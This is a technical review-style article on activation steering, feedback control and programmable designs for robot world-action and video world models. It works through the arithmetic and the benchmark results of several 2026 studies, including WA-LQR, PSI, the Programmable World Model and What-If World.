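1. At each layer, reduce the activations to 64 numbers that capture most of the difference between good and bad runs.
2. Set a target for how far the activations should lie along the good-minus-bad direction.
3. While the model runs, measure how far they are from the target.
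4. Add a correction proportional to that error.

To choose the size of the correction, the method treats the network as a system that changes from one layer to the next:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

Here t counts layers, not seconds. The deviation from the target at layer t is x(t), and the correction is u(t). A describes how a layer passes a deviation on to the next, and B describes how a correction enters. The method picks the corrections that minimise

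cost = Σ (Qx² + Ru²)

where Q is the penalty for missing the target and R is the penalty for interfering. (With 64 numbers, A, B, Q and R are matrices.) The solution always has the form u = −Kx, where K is called the gain.

Suppose x is a single number, with A = 0.9 and B = Q = R = 1. The deviation is 10 and one layer remains. Without a correction, the deviation becomes 9. A correction u makes it 9 + u, at a cost of

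u² + (9 + u)²

The cost is smallest when 2u + 2(9 + u) = 0, so u = −4.5 and K = 0.45. This gives a cost of 40.5, compared with 81 for either doing nothing or removing the deviation completely.

With more layers, the calculation works backwards from the last one. The gain at each layer is

K = ABP / (R + B²P)

where P is the lowest possible cost, from the next layer onwards, of a deviation of 1. At the last layer, P is 1. One layer earlier it is 1 + 0.405, because the deviation itself costs 1 and the best response to it costs another 40.5/100. The gain there is 0.9 × 1.405 / 2.405, or about 0.53. Starting from 10 with two layers left, the corrections are −5.3 and −1.7, and the deviation falls to 3.7 and then 1.7.

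If the activations are already on target, x is zero and so is the correction, whereas the fixed direction would still change them. Hong and colleagues also make R grow as the robot proceeds, which concentrates the steering in the early part of a task. In Cosmos-Policy, they edit the predicted images and robot states but not the part that holds the actions, so the edit can affect the robot's movements only through the rest of the network.

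### What local linearity assumes

A transformer layer is not linear. WA-LQR assumes that it behaves almost linearly for small changes e around a recorded run:

f(x + e) ≈ f(x) + Ae

For example, if f(x) = x² and x = 1, the slope A is 2. Increasing x by 0.1 gives an estimate of 1.2, close to the true 1.21, but increasing it by 1 gives 3 instead of 4.

Hong and colleagues tested the assumption by adding random changes to the activations. The estimated activations at the next layer had almost the same direction and length as the real ones. The matrices A were also similar for different inputs, which let the researchers calculate them on one task and reuse them on others.

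This check is less demanding than it sounds because it compares whole activations instead of the changes in them. Suppose a layer's output is (10, 0) without a change, the true effect of the change is (0, 1), and the estimated effect is (0, −1). The cosine similarity between the resulting activations, (10, 1) and (10, −1), is 0.98, even though the estimated effect is the opposite of the true one. Comparing the two effects directly would be a better test.

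The approximation should fail for large edits. It also covers only the layers within one step of the model's image generation. Generation takes several steps, and WA-LQR solves each one separately. The calculation does not represent what happens once the robot moves, when a few millimetres can determine whether the gripper catches the rim of a bowl.

### Success rates with and without steering

The table gives average success rates over three to five tasks, with 20 or 30 runs per task. Hong and colleagues report no steering results for DiT4DiT with a turned camera.

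| Model | Disturbance | No steering | Fixed direction | WA-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy | Camera | 46.0% | 49.3% | 59.3% |
| Cosmos-Policy | Gripper | 61.3% | 63.3% | 72.7% |
| Cosmos-Policy | Noise | 26.7% | 67.3% | 58.7% |
| DiT4DiT | Gripper | 65.7% | 65.8% | 71.7% |
| DiT4DiT | Noise | 15.6% | 43.3% | 48.9% |
| LingBot-VA | Camera | 48.0% | 41.0% | 51.0% |
| LingBot-VA | Gripper | 72.0% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
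| LingBot-VA | Noise | 59.0% | 38.0% | 56.0% |

WA-LQR's gains on noisy images are large for both Cosmos-Policy and DiT4DiT. Its gains for Cosmos-Policy on the camera and gripper are a little over two standard errors, so they are probably real but could be much smaller than measured. DiT4DiT's gain on the gripper is about one standard error and could easily be due to chance. The prompting baseline, which splits the instruction into subtasks, did not help Cosmos-Policy on the camera or gripper, and it cut success on noisy images to below 1 per cent.

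The fixed direction's 67.3 per cent is also the highest result in the strength test described above, which used the same five tasks. An engineer who had to choose the strength in advance might have done considerably worse.

Steering sometimes lowered success. On Cosmos-Policy and DiT4DiT, the fixed direction lowered it in 5 of 22 combinations of task and disturbance, while WA-LQR lowered it in none. On LingBot-VA, the fixed direction lowered it in 9 of 15 combinations and WA-LQR in 5. Many of these drops could be due to chance, but the fixed direction's average loss of 21 percentage points on noisy images is too large to be. Hong and colleagues don't report how steering affects undisturbed runs. Zhang and colleagues report that Cosmos-Policy completes 98.5 per cent of the standard LIBERO tasks, so a control that was always on could do a lot of harm there.

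### Success does not show which variable changed

None of these edits sets a named physical quantity. The direction for a turned camera is the difference between two sets of runs, and nobody knows how many degrees a given steering strength corresponds to. A higher success rate doesn't show that the model now represents the camera's angle correctly.

*Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* (2026) shows that task success can be misleading. Cosmos-Policy receives images from a main camera and from one on the robot's wrist. On tasks that disturb the main camera, it succeeded 80.5 per cent of the time. It still succeeded 66.6 per cent of the time when the researchers blacked out the main camera completely, but only 0.2 per cent without the wrist camera. An edit could therefore raise the score by making the model ignore the disturbed camera, which would be useful to the robot's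 owner but wouldn't correct the model's representation of the scene.

A related problem is that a robot's actions may barely depend on the details of the predicted video. In *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models whose action component could read the predicted future, then altered that future while the models ran. Mixing in noise changed the chosen actions by less than 1 per cent, but swapping the order of the two predicted moments cut success on disturbed tasks by 24 to 32 percentage points. These models depended on the order of events in the predictions and hardly at all on the exact content. An engineer could therefore set a ball's predicted speed perfectly in such a model without changing what the robot does.

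### Could anyone have known in advance?

The hinge loss predicted which models Hong and colleagues could steer. Steering improved Cosmos-Policy and DiT4DiT, which had a low loss, but not LingBot-VA, which had a high one. Across tasks and models, improvements also tended to be smaller when the loss was higher.

The researchers couldn't tell from LingBot-VA's activations which tasks shared a direction, so they used the task groups they had found for Cosmos-Policy. This may have made the comparison unfair to LingBot-VA, but steering also worked poorly on it when the directions came from the task being steered. In those three cases, WA-LQR changed its success rate from 65 to 70 per cent (camera), 65 to 75 (gripper) and 85 to 70 (noise). For Cosmos-Policy, the same cases went from 33 to 60, 47 to 60 and 37 to 73.

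This is the study's most valuable result for reliability. A warning that steering won't work on a particular robot is more useful than a few extra points of average success, because the engineer can then use something else. The evidence is still thin, since it covers only three models and the researchers did not decide in advance how high the loss could be before they would refuse to steer. The loss also doesn't predict how much a task will improve. With a turned camera, WA-LQR raised Cosmos-Policy's success rate from 57 to 83 per cent on one task and from 10 to 13 per cent on another. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they have no interpretable way to predict which tasks will share a direction, so each new setting needs its own analysis.

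Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboIRS*, provide a partial check. They trained linear classifiers to tell successful runs from failed ones and steered along the classifiers' weights. Cosmos-Policy's average success on eight disturbed tasks rose from 35.4 to 55.4 per cent. For π0.5, a vision-language-action model, it rose from 44.4 to 66.2 per cent on 15 tasks, while steering along a random direction had no effect. The classifiers for the three π0.5 tasks that didn't improve scored 0.70, 0.82 and 0.83, against an average of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That agrees with Hong and colleagues, though few people would have taken a score of 0.83 as a warning beforehand.

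The classifiers were much less informative about which way to push. Lei and colleagues chose the sign by trial, and for 6 of the 15 simulated tasks they ended up pushing towards what the classifier had learned to label as failure. Performance improved on five of those six. The researchers suggest that each direction represents some factor that a robot can have too much or too little of. If so, an accurate classifier can show an engineer where to intervene but not whether to add or subtract.

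Steering directions also didn't always transfer between scenes. One direction helped a robot pick up alphabet soup instead of butter, but it lowered success in another scene, where the robot was confusing the soup with salad dressing.

### Feedback while the robot works

While WA-LQR reacts to errors between layers, *SteerAct* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reacts to what happens over the course of a task. It uses 24 runs per task to pick the one SAE feature whose rises and falls best distinguish successful runs from failed ones. During a new run, it compares the feature's history with those examples and steers only when the history is long enough to judge and resembles the failed runs more than the successful ones.

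With the world-action model Fast-WAM, this raised the average success rate from 69.3 to 78.6 per cent on nine tasks with grippers, and from 23.3 to 26.8 per cent on nine tasks with robotic hands. The success rate on one of the hand tasks stayed at zero.

Choosing when to steer mattered more than adjusting how strongly to steer. On a separate set of tasks, π0.5 succeeded 23.6 per cent of the time without steering, 22.4 per cent when the system steered without checking either condition, and 36.1 per cent when it checked both. With the checks in place, an adjustable strength beat a fixed one by only about 2 percentage points on the gripper tasks.

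Both teams also ran trials on real robots. Lei and colleagues raised success from 18 to 38 per cent on two tasks, removing a memory module from a motherboard and unplugging a USB connector. Zhou and colleagues raised it from 31 to 52 per cent on three tasks that included folding cloth. But all these trials used π0.5, so the results for world-action models come only from simulation.

### Retraining on disturbed data

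Retraining copes with changed camera views far better than steering does. *ZimaBlue* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a world-action model on disturbed examples raised its success rate with changed camera views from 58.1 to 95.4 per cent. The model's overall success rate across seven kinds of disturbance rose by 5.3 percentage points, to 92 per cent. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a vision-language-action model fine-tuned on more than 20,000 successful disturbed runs reached 92.8 per cent on changed camera views. WA-LQR's best average for camera changes was 59.3 per cent. The gap is large, but it is only a rough guide because the models, tasks and severity of the disturbances differ.

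Steering takes much less data and training time. Lei and colleagues needed at most 20 recorded runs per task to find a direction, plus some trial runs to choose the strength, and training all the classifiers for a task took under three minutes. But steering doesn't solve the problem of unexpected disturbances. Hong and colleagues built their directions from examples of the same kind of disturbance they were trying to correct, and someone with those examples could also train on them.

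Retraining has gaps too. *PICA-WAM* (2026) found that training on altered images left some late video layers more sensitive than before to unfamiliar changes in appearance, and that this sensitivity still affected the robot's actions. Even without steering, measuring activations could show developers which disturbances the retrained model hasn't learned to ignore.

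## PSI and the Programmable World Model, built with controls from the start

Steering means finding something to adjust inside a network that has already been trained. Two recent systems are instead built with controls, as Steerling-8B is for named concepts in text. Probabilistic Structure Integration (PSI), from Stanford, trains a network to accept motion as an input. The Programmable World Model, from the research group Alaya Lab, keeps the state of the world in ordinary code and uses a network to draw it.

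### Predicting any patch from any others

Kotar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *World Modeling with Probabilistic Structure Integration*, describe PSI as a cycle:

1. Train a network to predict any part of a video from any other parts.
2. Extract structure from a scene, such as motion, depth and objects, by altering the input and comparing the predictions.
3. Turn that structure into new tokens and continue training on them, so that people can use them as controls.

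For the first step, PSI divides each frame into small patches and puts a pointer before the content of each patch, to say where in the video it belongs:

p₀, v₀, p₁, v₁, …, pₖ → probabilities for vₖ

Here p is a location and v is the content there. The order of the patches is random during training, so the network learns to predict a patch from whichever others come before it. The code for each patch depends only on that patch's own pixels, so a user can replace one patch without changing the rest of the input. The main version has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 3 million video clips.

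A single photo rarely determines what happens next, so PSI can generate many different second frames from it. Kotar and colleagues found that revealing less than a tenth of the second frame's patches was often enough to nearly determine the rest. The model is controllable because the revealed patches don't have to come from a real second frame.

### Moving one patch

Suppose a photo shows a cup and a knife on a table, and we want to know which pixels belong to the cup.

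1. Give the network the photo as the first frame.
2. Copy a patch from the cup and place it slightly further right in an otherwise empty second frame.
3. Let the network fill in the rest of the second frame.
4. Compare the frames and mark every pixel that moved with the patch.

If the network has learned that objects move as wholes, the entire cup will move and the knife will stay where it was.

Other comparisons reveal other structures. To track a point between two real frames, Kotar and colleagues add a faint dot to the first one and find the patch of the second whose predicted content changes most. To estimate depth, they ask for the same scene from a camera shifted sideways by a distance b. A point that moves d pixels in the picture then has a depth of

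z = b/d

in arbitrary units. A cup that moves 10 pixels is therefore half as far away as a wall that moves 5.

Copying a patch is a clumsy way to control the network because the patch brings its colour and lighting with it, and the network may move the cup's shadow too. Kotar and colleagues therefore added motion tokens, which specify how far and in which direction each patch moves between frames. These tokens sit between the two frames in the sequence, so the network can predict motion from the first frame or draw the second frame to match a motion the user chooses. The user can now move the cup by placing a single arrow on it.

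### What the motion tokens add

Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Object Understanding with a Physically Controllable World Model*, a follow-up presented at the computer vision conference CVPR, call such an arrow a virtual poke. They find objects by poking one point in several directions and scoring every pixel by how well its predicted motion agrees with the pokes:

score = average of v · f

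where v is the poke and f is the motion predicted at that pixel. Suppose we poke the cup with (2, 0) and then (0, 2). A pixel on the cup follows both times, so it scores 4 and 4, an average of 4. If the knife happens to move by (−1, 0) the first time and (0, 1) the second, it scores −2 and 2, an average of 0. A threshold between 0 and 4 keeps the cup and drops the knife.

A knife that moves without being poked is a realistic example. Venkatesh and colleagues report that poking one object also moves others, and that averaging over eight pokes suppresses this effect. Averaging works for outlining objects, but someone who wants to move only the cup needs a single prediction to be correct. If the knife also moves, that prediction fails the specificity test.

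The table compares PSI with motion tokens, PSI without them, and the best other method in the same comparison. Overlap is the area shared by the predicted and correct outlines, divided by the total area they cover together.

| Task | Measure | PSI without motion tokens | PSI with motion tokens | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining a movable object from one point | Overlap (higher is better) | 0.576 | 0.681 | 0.623 |
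| Drawing a scene from a new viewpoint | PSNR, picture accuracy (higher is better) | 14.49 | 18.27 | 16.14 |
| Predicting YouTube video half a second ahead | VID, an error score (lower is better) | 307 | 173 | 340 |

The improvement in video prediction matters most here because it suggests that a control can also improve the underlying model. Without motion tokens, PSI often made the safe prediction that nothing would move. Having to generate motion tokens first made it predict a specific motion.

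The closest thing to a test of effect is a benchmark in which the model must move an object to a specified place in three dimensions. In Kotar and colleagues' comparison, PSI scored 0.797 for placing the object correctly, against 0.722 for the best rival. But the motion is computed outside PSI. Another network estimates the depth of the scene, a short calculation turns the requested movement into an arrow for every pixel of the object, and the background gets arrows of length zero. PSI then generates the resulting image. The benchmark therefore shows that PSI can follow detailed instructions about motion, but not that it can work out the motion itself.

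Virtual pokes are a better test of what PSI has learned, since the user specifies one arrow and the network predicts the consequences. Venkatesh and colleagues use them to infer which objects support others. If poking the lower of two books moves the upper one with probability 0.9, while poking the upper one moves the lower with probability 0.1, the lower book probably supports the upper one. A robot clearing the pile should take the upper book first.

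PSI has not yet discovered its own controls, although the idea of a cycle suggests it should. In the CVPR version, the motion tokens came from SEA-RAFT, a separate network trained on labelled examples of motion. Kotar and colleagues acknowledge that they designed every query by hand, that motion is the only structure they have shown to help when put back into training, and that long-term memory is an open problem. The CVPR model learned from pairs of frames at most a second apart.

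### Seeing a cup move and making it move

A motion token specifies that the cup moves, but not why. If cups in the training videos often moved because someone bumped the table, the network may infer a bump and predict that the knife moves too. Statisticians write the probability of y given that we observe x as p(y | x), and the probability of y given that someone sets x from outside as p(y | do(x)). An engineer who wants to know what pushing the cup will do needs p(y | do(x)).

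Kotar and colleagues say that PSI has no sharp line between the two. They expect better controls to bring it closer to clean interventions, and the move from copied patches to arrows supports this expectation. Venkatesh and colleagues also tell the network that the camera is still, which rules out one alternative explanation for the motion. Kotar and colleagues add that no real intervention is perfectly clean either, since a doctor giving an injection relies on learned perception to know that the syringe worked. That is a fair point about science in general, but a doctor can confirm the dose in other ways, such as a blood test, whereas nothing in PSI's output shows whether the knife moved because of the cup or because of an imagined bump.

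PSI's controls also cover only what a motion token can express. A user can double a ball's speed by making the arrow 10 pixels long instead of 5, but PSI has no token for the ball's mass or the table's friction.

### A cat that never reaches the bed

PSI's short clips don't establish what happens to things that go out of the camera's view. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 23 video generators. In one scene, a cat is about to jump onto a bed when the camera turns away. When the camera turns back, the cat should be on the bed, but it may still be on the floor, have vanished, or have split into several cats.

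A bad result could have a trivial cause, such as a camera that never turned away. Lu and colleagues therefore scored the cat's return only in videos where it had left the picture and come back clearly enough to judge, and they used 2,547 human judgments to calibrate the automatic scoring. Across 9,600 videos, models typically failed by resuming an event from where it had stopped when the camera turned away. They did worse on changes that happen in place than on movements to another location. In Wan, the one model family the paper highlights, the score for the state of returning objects fell from 0.66 to 0.62 as the model grew from 1.3 to 14 billion parameters.

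Lu and colleagues conclude that models need a memory for hidden changes, and training that rewards the right outcome when an object returns. Lin (2026), in *Persistent Computational State*, replies that blaming the models is an incomplete explanation, and for some models the wrong one. The software that runs them discards their internal state between requests, on the assumption that it can be recomputed later. Lin argues that this assumption is false for world models. Saving the state should help when a user returns to a place, but it would not by itself make the cat finish its jump, because someone or something still has to work out what happened while the camera was elsewhere.

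Another answer is to take the state out of the network, which World Labs' *3D as code* (2026) calls "externalization of state into structured artifacts". The essay compares asking a language model to sort a million numbers directly with asking it to write a sorting program and then running that program. Almost everyone would choose the program, because people can read it, test it and run it again with the same result. World Labs argues that three-dimensional scenes can do for space what code does for logic. A designer can open such a scene in familiar tools, correct a wall and rerun the simulation, and several players or robots can share it.

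World Labs sells tools for making 3D worlds, so the argument suits its business, but the sorting example is a good one. Its limitation is that nobody can specify how a crowded street behaves as exactly as they can specify sorting.

### Keeping the state in a small engine

The Programmable World Model puts this idea into practice for games. As Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable World Model*, describe it, a user supplies a picture and a description of the game. A detector finds the people and objects in the picture and puts a three-dimensional box around each. A coding agent, which is a language model that can also interpret images, then writes a program that gives the boxes attributes, such as health and team, and rules, such as who can shoot whom and what happens when they do. From then on, each step of the game works like this:

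state and action → new state → control maps → video

A small engine runs the program to produce the new state. The state compiler, a fixed procedure, calculates where each box appears from the current camera position and paints that region of the frame with the object's identity, category, and direction of motion (left, right, up, down, forward, backward or static). A video model then generates the frames.

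Take a ball rolling at 5 centimetres per step. To double its speed, a user changes the number 5 to 10 in the program. Without friction, the ball then moves 10 centimetres at every step, even in the next room or behind a wall, because the program stores the speed and no network has to retain it, unlike with the edits that faded during rollouts. If the program includes friction, the ball also stops in the right place. In the engine, readability, effect, specificity and persistence come from the code, provided the code is correct.

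The video model has to draw a faster ball using a box that moves further between frames, with a label such as "left", because it never receives the ball's speed.

### 94 and 98 per cent

Huang and colleagues built CombatStateBench, a set of 50 short combat scenes, to test whether the video matches the engine. A vision-language model counted the living characters in 400 frames, and a frame passed if the count matched the engine's. The model also looked at three frames after each of 50 deaths and judged whether any showed a dead character.

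| Model | How it learned about events | Correct counts | Deaths shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmable World Model | Boxes from the engine | 94% | 98% |
| LingBot-World-V2 | Changes to the text prompt | 40.75% | 8% |
| YUME | Changes to the text prompt | 32% | 58% |

These differences are large, and the system also matched or beat both rivals on four measures of video quality. But the rivals could not take boxes as input, so the comparison shows that an engine with boxes beats a text prompt without showing how much of the improvement comes from the engine. The scoring is also lenient, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. If the player shot one guard and the video showed a different guard dying, both scores would still be perfect, because the number of living characters would be right and a dead character would be visible.

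In October, *PROWBench* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduced a stricter test. It gave several video models inputs made from the same engine records and checked whether each event had the right outcome at the right time. On 20 gunfight scenes, the Programmable World Model succeeded in 85 per cent of interactions, compared with 45 to 65 per cent for four other models. It also placed people most accurately, with an average overlap of 0.602 between the engine's boxes and the people in the video. Two equal boxes overlap by 0.6 when one is shifted sideways by a quarter of its width.

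The advantage is much smaller in a fairer comparison, but it remains. Three of the four rivals were better at showing each action on schedule, with the best scoring 97.5 per cent against 87.5. The test is small and comes from the same lab, and nobody has yet calibrated its AI judge against human judges.

### When the picture ignores the engine

Even in the best result here, about one interaction in seven went wrong on screen although the engine had it right. Other models in *PROWBench* made different errors, including two general video models, MiniMax-H3 and Seedance 2.5. MiniMax-H3 swapped the appearances of two people in 12 of 62 scenes, because a box marks where someone is but not what they look like. Seedance 2.5 drew a horse facing the camera when it should have faced away. General models also sometimes left the coloured boxes visible in the finished video.

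Results were worse on longer videos. Huang and colleagues tested five models, though not the Programmable World Model, on 30-second recordings. The average overlap with the engine's boxes was between 0.175 and 0.280, and between 0.053 and 0.131 for people and objects that left the picture and returned. In one scene, a pedestrian walked out of view after about 4 seconds and came back 13 seconds later. All four models shown had placed the pedestrian well at first, with an overlap of about 0.6, but after the pedestrian returned, the overlaps were 0.34, 0.30, 0.17 and 0.01.

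The engine's state was correct throughout, and these models received pictures made from it. An outside program keeps track of where the pedestrian is, but a model can still fail to draw the pedestrian there. This is an annoying glitch in a game, but it creates a wrong label when a robot's vision system trains on the video, because the engine records a person where the picture may show empty pavement.

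Some designs deliberately leave much of the output to the video model. *BoxWorld* (2026), which also combines authored rules with boxes, lets the boxes influence generation only at high noise levels, early in the process of turning noise into a picture. The video model then generates the finer details without guidance from the boxes.

### Only what someone wrote down

More detailed controls, such as a skeleton for every character or the exact shape of every surface, would leave less to chance. Huang and colleagues give two reasons for stopping at boxes: detailed labels are expensive to collect, and the same details have to be generated when the system runs. Software can extract the position of every limb from a training video of a man falling. In a new game, the program has only the instruction that he should fall. It would have to invent the movement of each limb, and the result may look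 unlike anything in training. A tipping box is easy to program, and the video model was trained on enough footage of people falling to fill in the rest.

The drawback is that users can't set anything the boxes leave out. They can make the man fall to the left but can't choose which arm he puts out. PSI has a similar limit with friction and mass, which its developers plan to address by repeating the cycle, adding depth and objects as tokens and eventually finding new structures automatically. Users of the Programmable World Model can already tell the coding agent to add another attribute or rule, though this requires more work from them.

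Rules also have a coverage problem, because they handle only the events someone wrote rules for. Suppose the ball hits a vase, and the program has no rule for breaking things. The engine keeps the vase intact, but the video model, which has learned from footage, may draw it broken. The two then disagree, and a later rule in the engine might let a character pick up the vase and fill it with water. A learned model covers far more of these unplanned events, but with no guarantee of getting them right.

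Huang and colleagues reply that learned states accumulate errors. A network that predicts a character's health may get it slightly wrong, then use the wrong value for its next prediction, whereas an engine subtracts 10 from 50 and gets 40 every time. People can also inspect and correct a rule. Language models have made rules much easier to write. Kimi K2.5, for instance, wrote *BoxWorld*'s engines from a shared template. But these rules still need testing, and a coding agent that omits a rule about vases will omit it from every game it writes.

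Other systems keep an explicit state but learn how it changes. *Marionette* (2026) predicts characters' three-dimensional poses, computes the geometry with a fixed renderer, and uses a video model only for appearance. In *Beyond Pixel Histories*, the network itself simulates a hidden three-dimensional scene. Both could handle events for which nobody has written a rule, but their errors would accumulate, which Huang and colleagues want to avoid.

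### A program beside the network

The Programmable World Model does change activations. Its developers froze a pretrained video model, LingBot-World, and trained a second network to turn the control maps into additions at several layers:

h ← h + r

This has the same form as adding a steering vector, except that r varies across the picture, changes with every frame and is learned from examples of the right result. In that sense the system is a successful case of steering, and it suggests that training the control matters more than where it enters the network.

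But it steers only how the scene is drawn. The rule that a bullet removes health, the speed of the ball and the friction of the table are all in the engine. Without the engine, the video model would go back to predicting what happens next, no better than before. *Video Generation Meets Agent Harness* (2026), a survey, accordingly groups the system with others in which a program holds the state and a video model only turns it into realistic frames. The system as a whole is programmable, but the network inside it has become a renderer that takes instructions.

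Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WorldRuler*, connect the program and the network more tightly. Suppose a switch opens a gate that is out of view. The program records the gate as open, and the video model must draw it open when it first appears. While the video is forming, a linear probe reads the gate's state ŝ from the features a in that part of the picture, and the system corrects them towards the program's target s*:

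correction = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹(s* − ŝ), where ŝ = Aa + b

Here A and b are the probe's weights and constant. For a single attribute, this is the calculation that changed a probe's reading from 7 to 12. It has the same weakness, because it guarantees the right reading whether or not the gate looks open. Zhai and colleagues recognise this and judge the finished video separately. They also train another adjustment on pairs of videos that differ in the chosen attribute, so that the rest of the gate's appearance changes to match. Unlike the Programmable World Model, *WorldRuler* checks its own output. If the gate still looks closed, the program keeps its record that the gate is open and the system tries to correct the next stretch of video.

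Even here, the program controls when the gate opens. The original argument for programmable models was that an engineer could instead correct one variable and rely on the network's own knowledge of the world to work out the consequences. PSI partly achieves this. A poke to the lower book moves the upper one without anyone having written a rule about books, but the same poke may also move something across the room. The Programmable World Model stays consistent by leaving as few consequences as possible to the network.

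## What a claim of reliable control would have to show

The owner of a robot that works near people needs to know how often an edit fails. Some claims about world models need much more evidence than others, and the survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, September 2026) ranks them in three levels.

| Level | Claim | Basic test |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Predictions keep track of what matters for the task, such as where a cup is | Compare predictions with what really happened, step by step |
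| Controllable | Predictions also change correctly when the action changes | Start twice from the same state, change one action, and compare both predictions with reality |
| Actionable | Using the predictions improves a measured result | Run the same controller with and without the model, with equal computing power |

For the middle level, let a and a′ be two actions with different real effects. With do(a) again marking an action set from outside, the model must satisfy

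p(next state | history, do(a)) ≠ p(next state | history, do(a′))

Wang and colleagues also require the predicted effect of changing an action to match the real effect. A model that sent a ball left whenever someone pushed it right would fail this test, even though its predictions respond to the action. A model can also predict recorded data accurately without using the actions. For example, skilled drivers brake when they see an obstacle, so a model can learn to predict a stop from the obstacle and ignore the brake pedal. The survey therefore recommends shuffling or hiding the actions. If the predictions stay just as accurate, the model wasn't using the actions.

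The survey is about actions, but the same test also applies to editing an internal variable. Each level is meant to build on the one before, although a study can reach the third without testing the second. The work on steering robots did this when it raised success rates without setting any named variable.

### Two videos that should differ in one way

In *What-If World*, Cai, Song and colleagues (2026) tested nine video generators at the controllable level. They wrote 319 pairs of prompts for real frames from driving and robot-arm recordings. The prompts in each pair describe the same scene but differ in one physical detail, such as whether a car creeps forward gently or launches as fast as it can. Neither prompt mentions the outcome, so the model has to predict how far the car gets.

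An AI judge checked each video separately for whether it followed the prompt, obeyed physics and kept the scene stable. It then compared the two videos and checked whether their endings differed in the right way. The judge agreed with human labels 82 per cent of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other (84 per cent).

Grok Imagine, the best model on the paired checks, passed 51.7 per cent of them, compared with 69.0 per cent of the separate ones. HunyuanVideo-1.5's pass rate on physics fell from 64.4 to 12.2 per cent. The share of pairs with the right difference in outcome varied widely between physical variables.

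| What changed | Example | Right outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Force or degree | Accelerating gently or hard | 40.4% |
| Position of the action | A grasp on target or slightly off | 30.9% |
| Material | Gripping a rigid block or a sponge | 23.9% |
| Obstacles | A traffic cone in the way or not | 15.5% |
| Order of events | Closing the gripper before or after reaching the object | 15.3% |
| Friction | Braking on dry asphalt or on ice | 14.2% |

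Changes to an object's mass did worst, at 7.4 per cent. Cai and colleagues suggest that the models respond to visible features, since a light cup and a heavy block can look alike in the first frame. This makes it less likely that friction or mass can be found as an internal variable, because a model that does not respond to a quantity may have no variable for it that could be set.

The benchmark's main argument is that checking each video separately misses failures that only comparing the pair reveals. Such failures occur, but less often than the headline gap suggests. Both videos passed every separate check in 314 pairs, and only 8.3 per cent of those pairs had the wrong outcome. Most wrong outcomes therefore came from pairs in which at least one video had a visible fault. The hidden failures are still the worst for a robot that plans, because it would see two convincing futures and no difference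 between braking gently and braking hard.

*What-If World* tests prompts, and it scores the direction of a change but not its size, because a word like "hard" doesn't specify an amount. A test of internal edits could use the same design with numbers in place of the words.

### Editing a model as one would edit a simulator

Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, did this for internal edits, using small worlds with exact answers. They changed the state of a simulator, made the matching edit in a network, and compared the network's next prediction with the simulator's next output. Two scores keep the intended effect apart from the side effects:

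edit index = (distance to unedited world − distance to edited world) / (sum of the two distances)

edit fidelity = 1 − (error with the edit / error without it)

The index covers only the parts of the output that should change and runs from −1 (no change) to +1 (exactly the right change). The fidelity covers the whole output. Both scores use the edited world as the right answer. If an edited prediction is 1 unit from the edited world and 3 from the unedited one, the index is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. If the edit also cuts the total error from 4 to 3, the fidelity is (4 − 3)/4 = 0.25. An edit counted as successful if its index reached 0.4 and its fidelity reached 0.25.

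One world was Othello, with variants that changed where players could place discs or stopped discs from flipping. In the other, Rayworld, two discs glided across a plane, and the network received the scene only as a row of 128 pixels. All the networks had the same architecture apart from their input and output layers, and all predicted nearly as well as possible.

| World | Linear probe score (1 is perfect) | Best edit index using probes | Edit index using an inverse map |
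|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.975 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Simpler placement, with flipping | 0.947 | +0.35 | +0.66 |
| Simpler placement, no flipping | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flipping | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.93 |
| Rayworld | 0.872 | −0.10 | +0.59 |

Editing failed most completely in the Othello variant where the board was easiest to read from the network. In that variant, each square ends up with the same colour of disc in every game, so the network never needs to represent colour separately from position. The success of editing in Othello-GPT doesn't carry over even to another version of Othello, so evidence of control has to come from the particular model in use.

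The inverse map is a second network that takes the simulator's full state and calculates activations to write into the model. It worked in Rayworld where the probes failed, but it needs every variable at once. In Rayworld that means eight numbers, the positions and velocities of two discs, but nobody could supply a complete list for a kitchen. Brodjian and colleagues think the map writes a rough drawing of the next frame instead of setting the discs' positions in any deeper sense. Their main tests cover only one step of prediction.

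One change to training made a model easier to control. In a version of Rayworld with 8 pixels, researchers trained the network to show each frame from a new viewpoint. The network received the viewpoint only after fixing its latent state, so that state had to work for every possible view. The edit index rose from +0.21 to +0.55 for one probe method and from −0.07 to +0.42 for the other, though the gain was smaller with 128 pixels. Developers who want control may do better to train for it than to search for it after training.

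### Being right about the question asked

Testing every variable in every situation would never end. *Physically Viable World Models* (Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues, May 2026) argues that such testing is also unnecessary, because a world model should be the simplest one that can answer a particular question about an action. A robot pouring a drink has to get the volume right but doesn't have to predict the reflections in the glass.

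The question also says what counts as correct. Suppose the target is 100 millilitres, give or take 5, with no more than 2 spilled:

95 ≤ volume received ≤ 105 and volume spilled ≤ 2

A robot has to tilt a glass for longer to pour a viscous liquid like honey. Thick and thin liquids can look the same while they stand still, so more video of full glasses wouldn't help the robot tell them apart. Thorpe and colleagues had a simulated robot make a trial pour, then searched for the viscosity that best explained how fast the second glass filled, how much liquid stayed behind and how much spilled. The robot used that estimate to plan the real pour.

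In another example, the paper describes a flooded road rebuilt from aerial images, with simulated water and a truck added. The truck failed the safety condition under the assumed values for the vehicle and terrain. But the images alone couldn't show the water's depth, the tyres' grip or the ground's firmness, and the paper says a model should state such assumptions or give a conditional answer. Steering needs the same caution, because an engineer might find a variable for viscosity and set it exactly, and the robot would still spill the drink if the engineer had guessed the wrong value.

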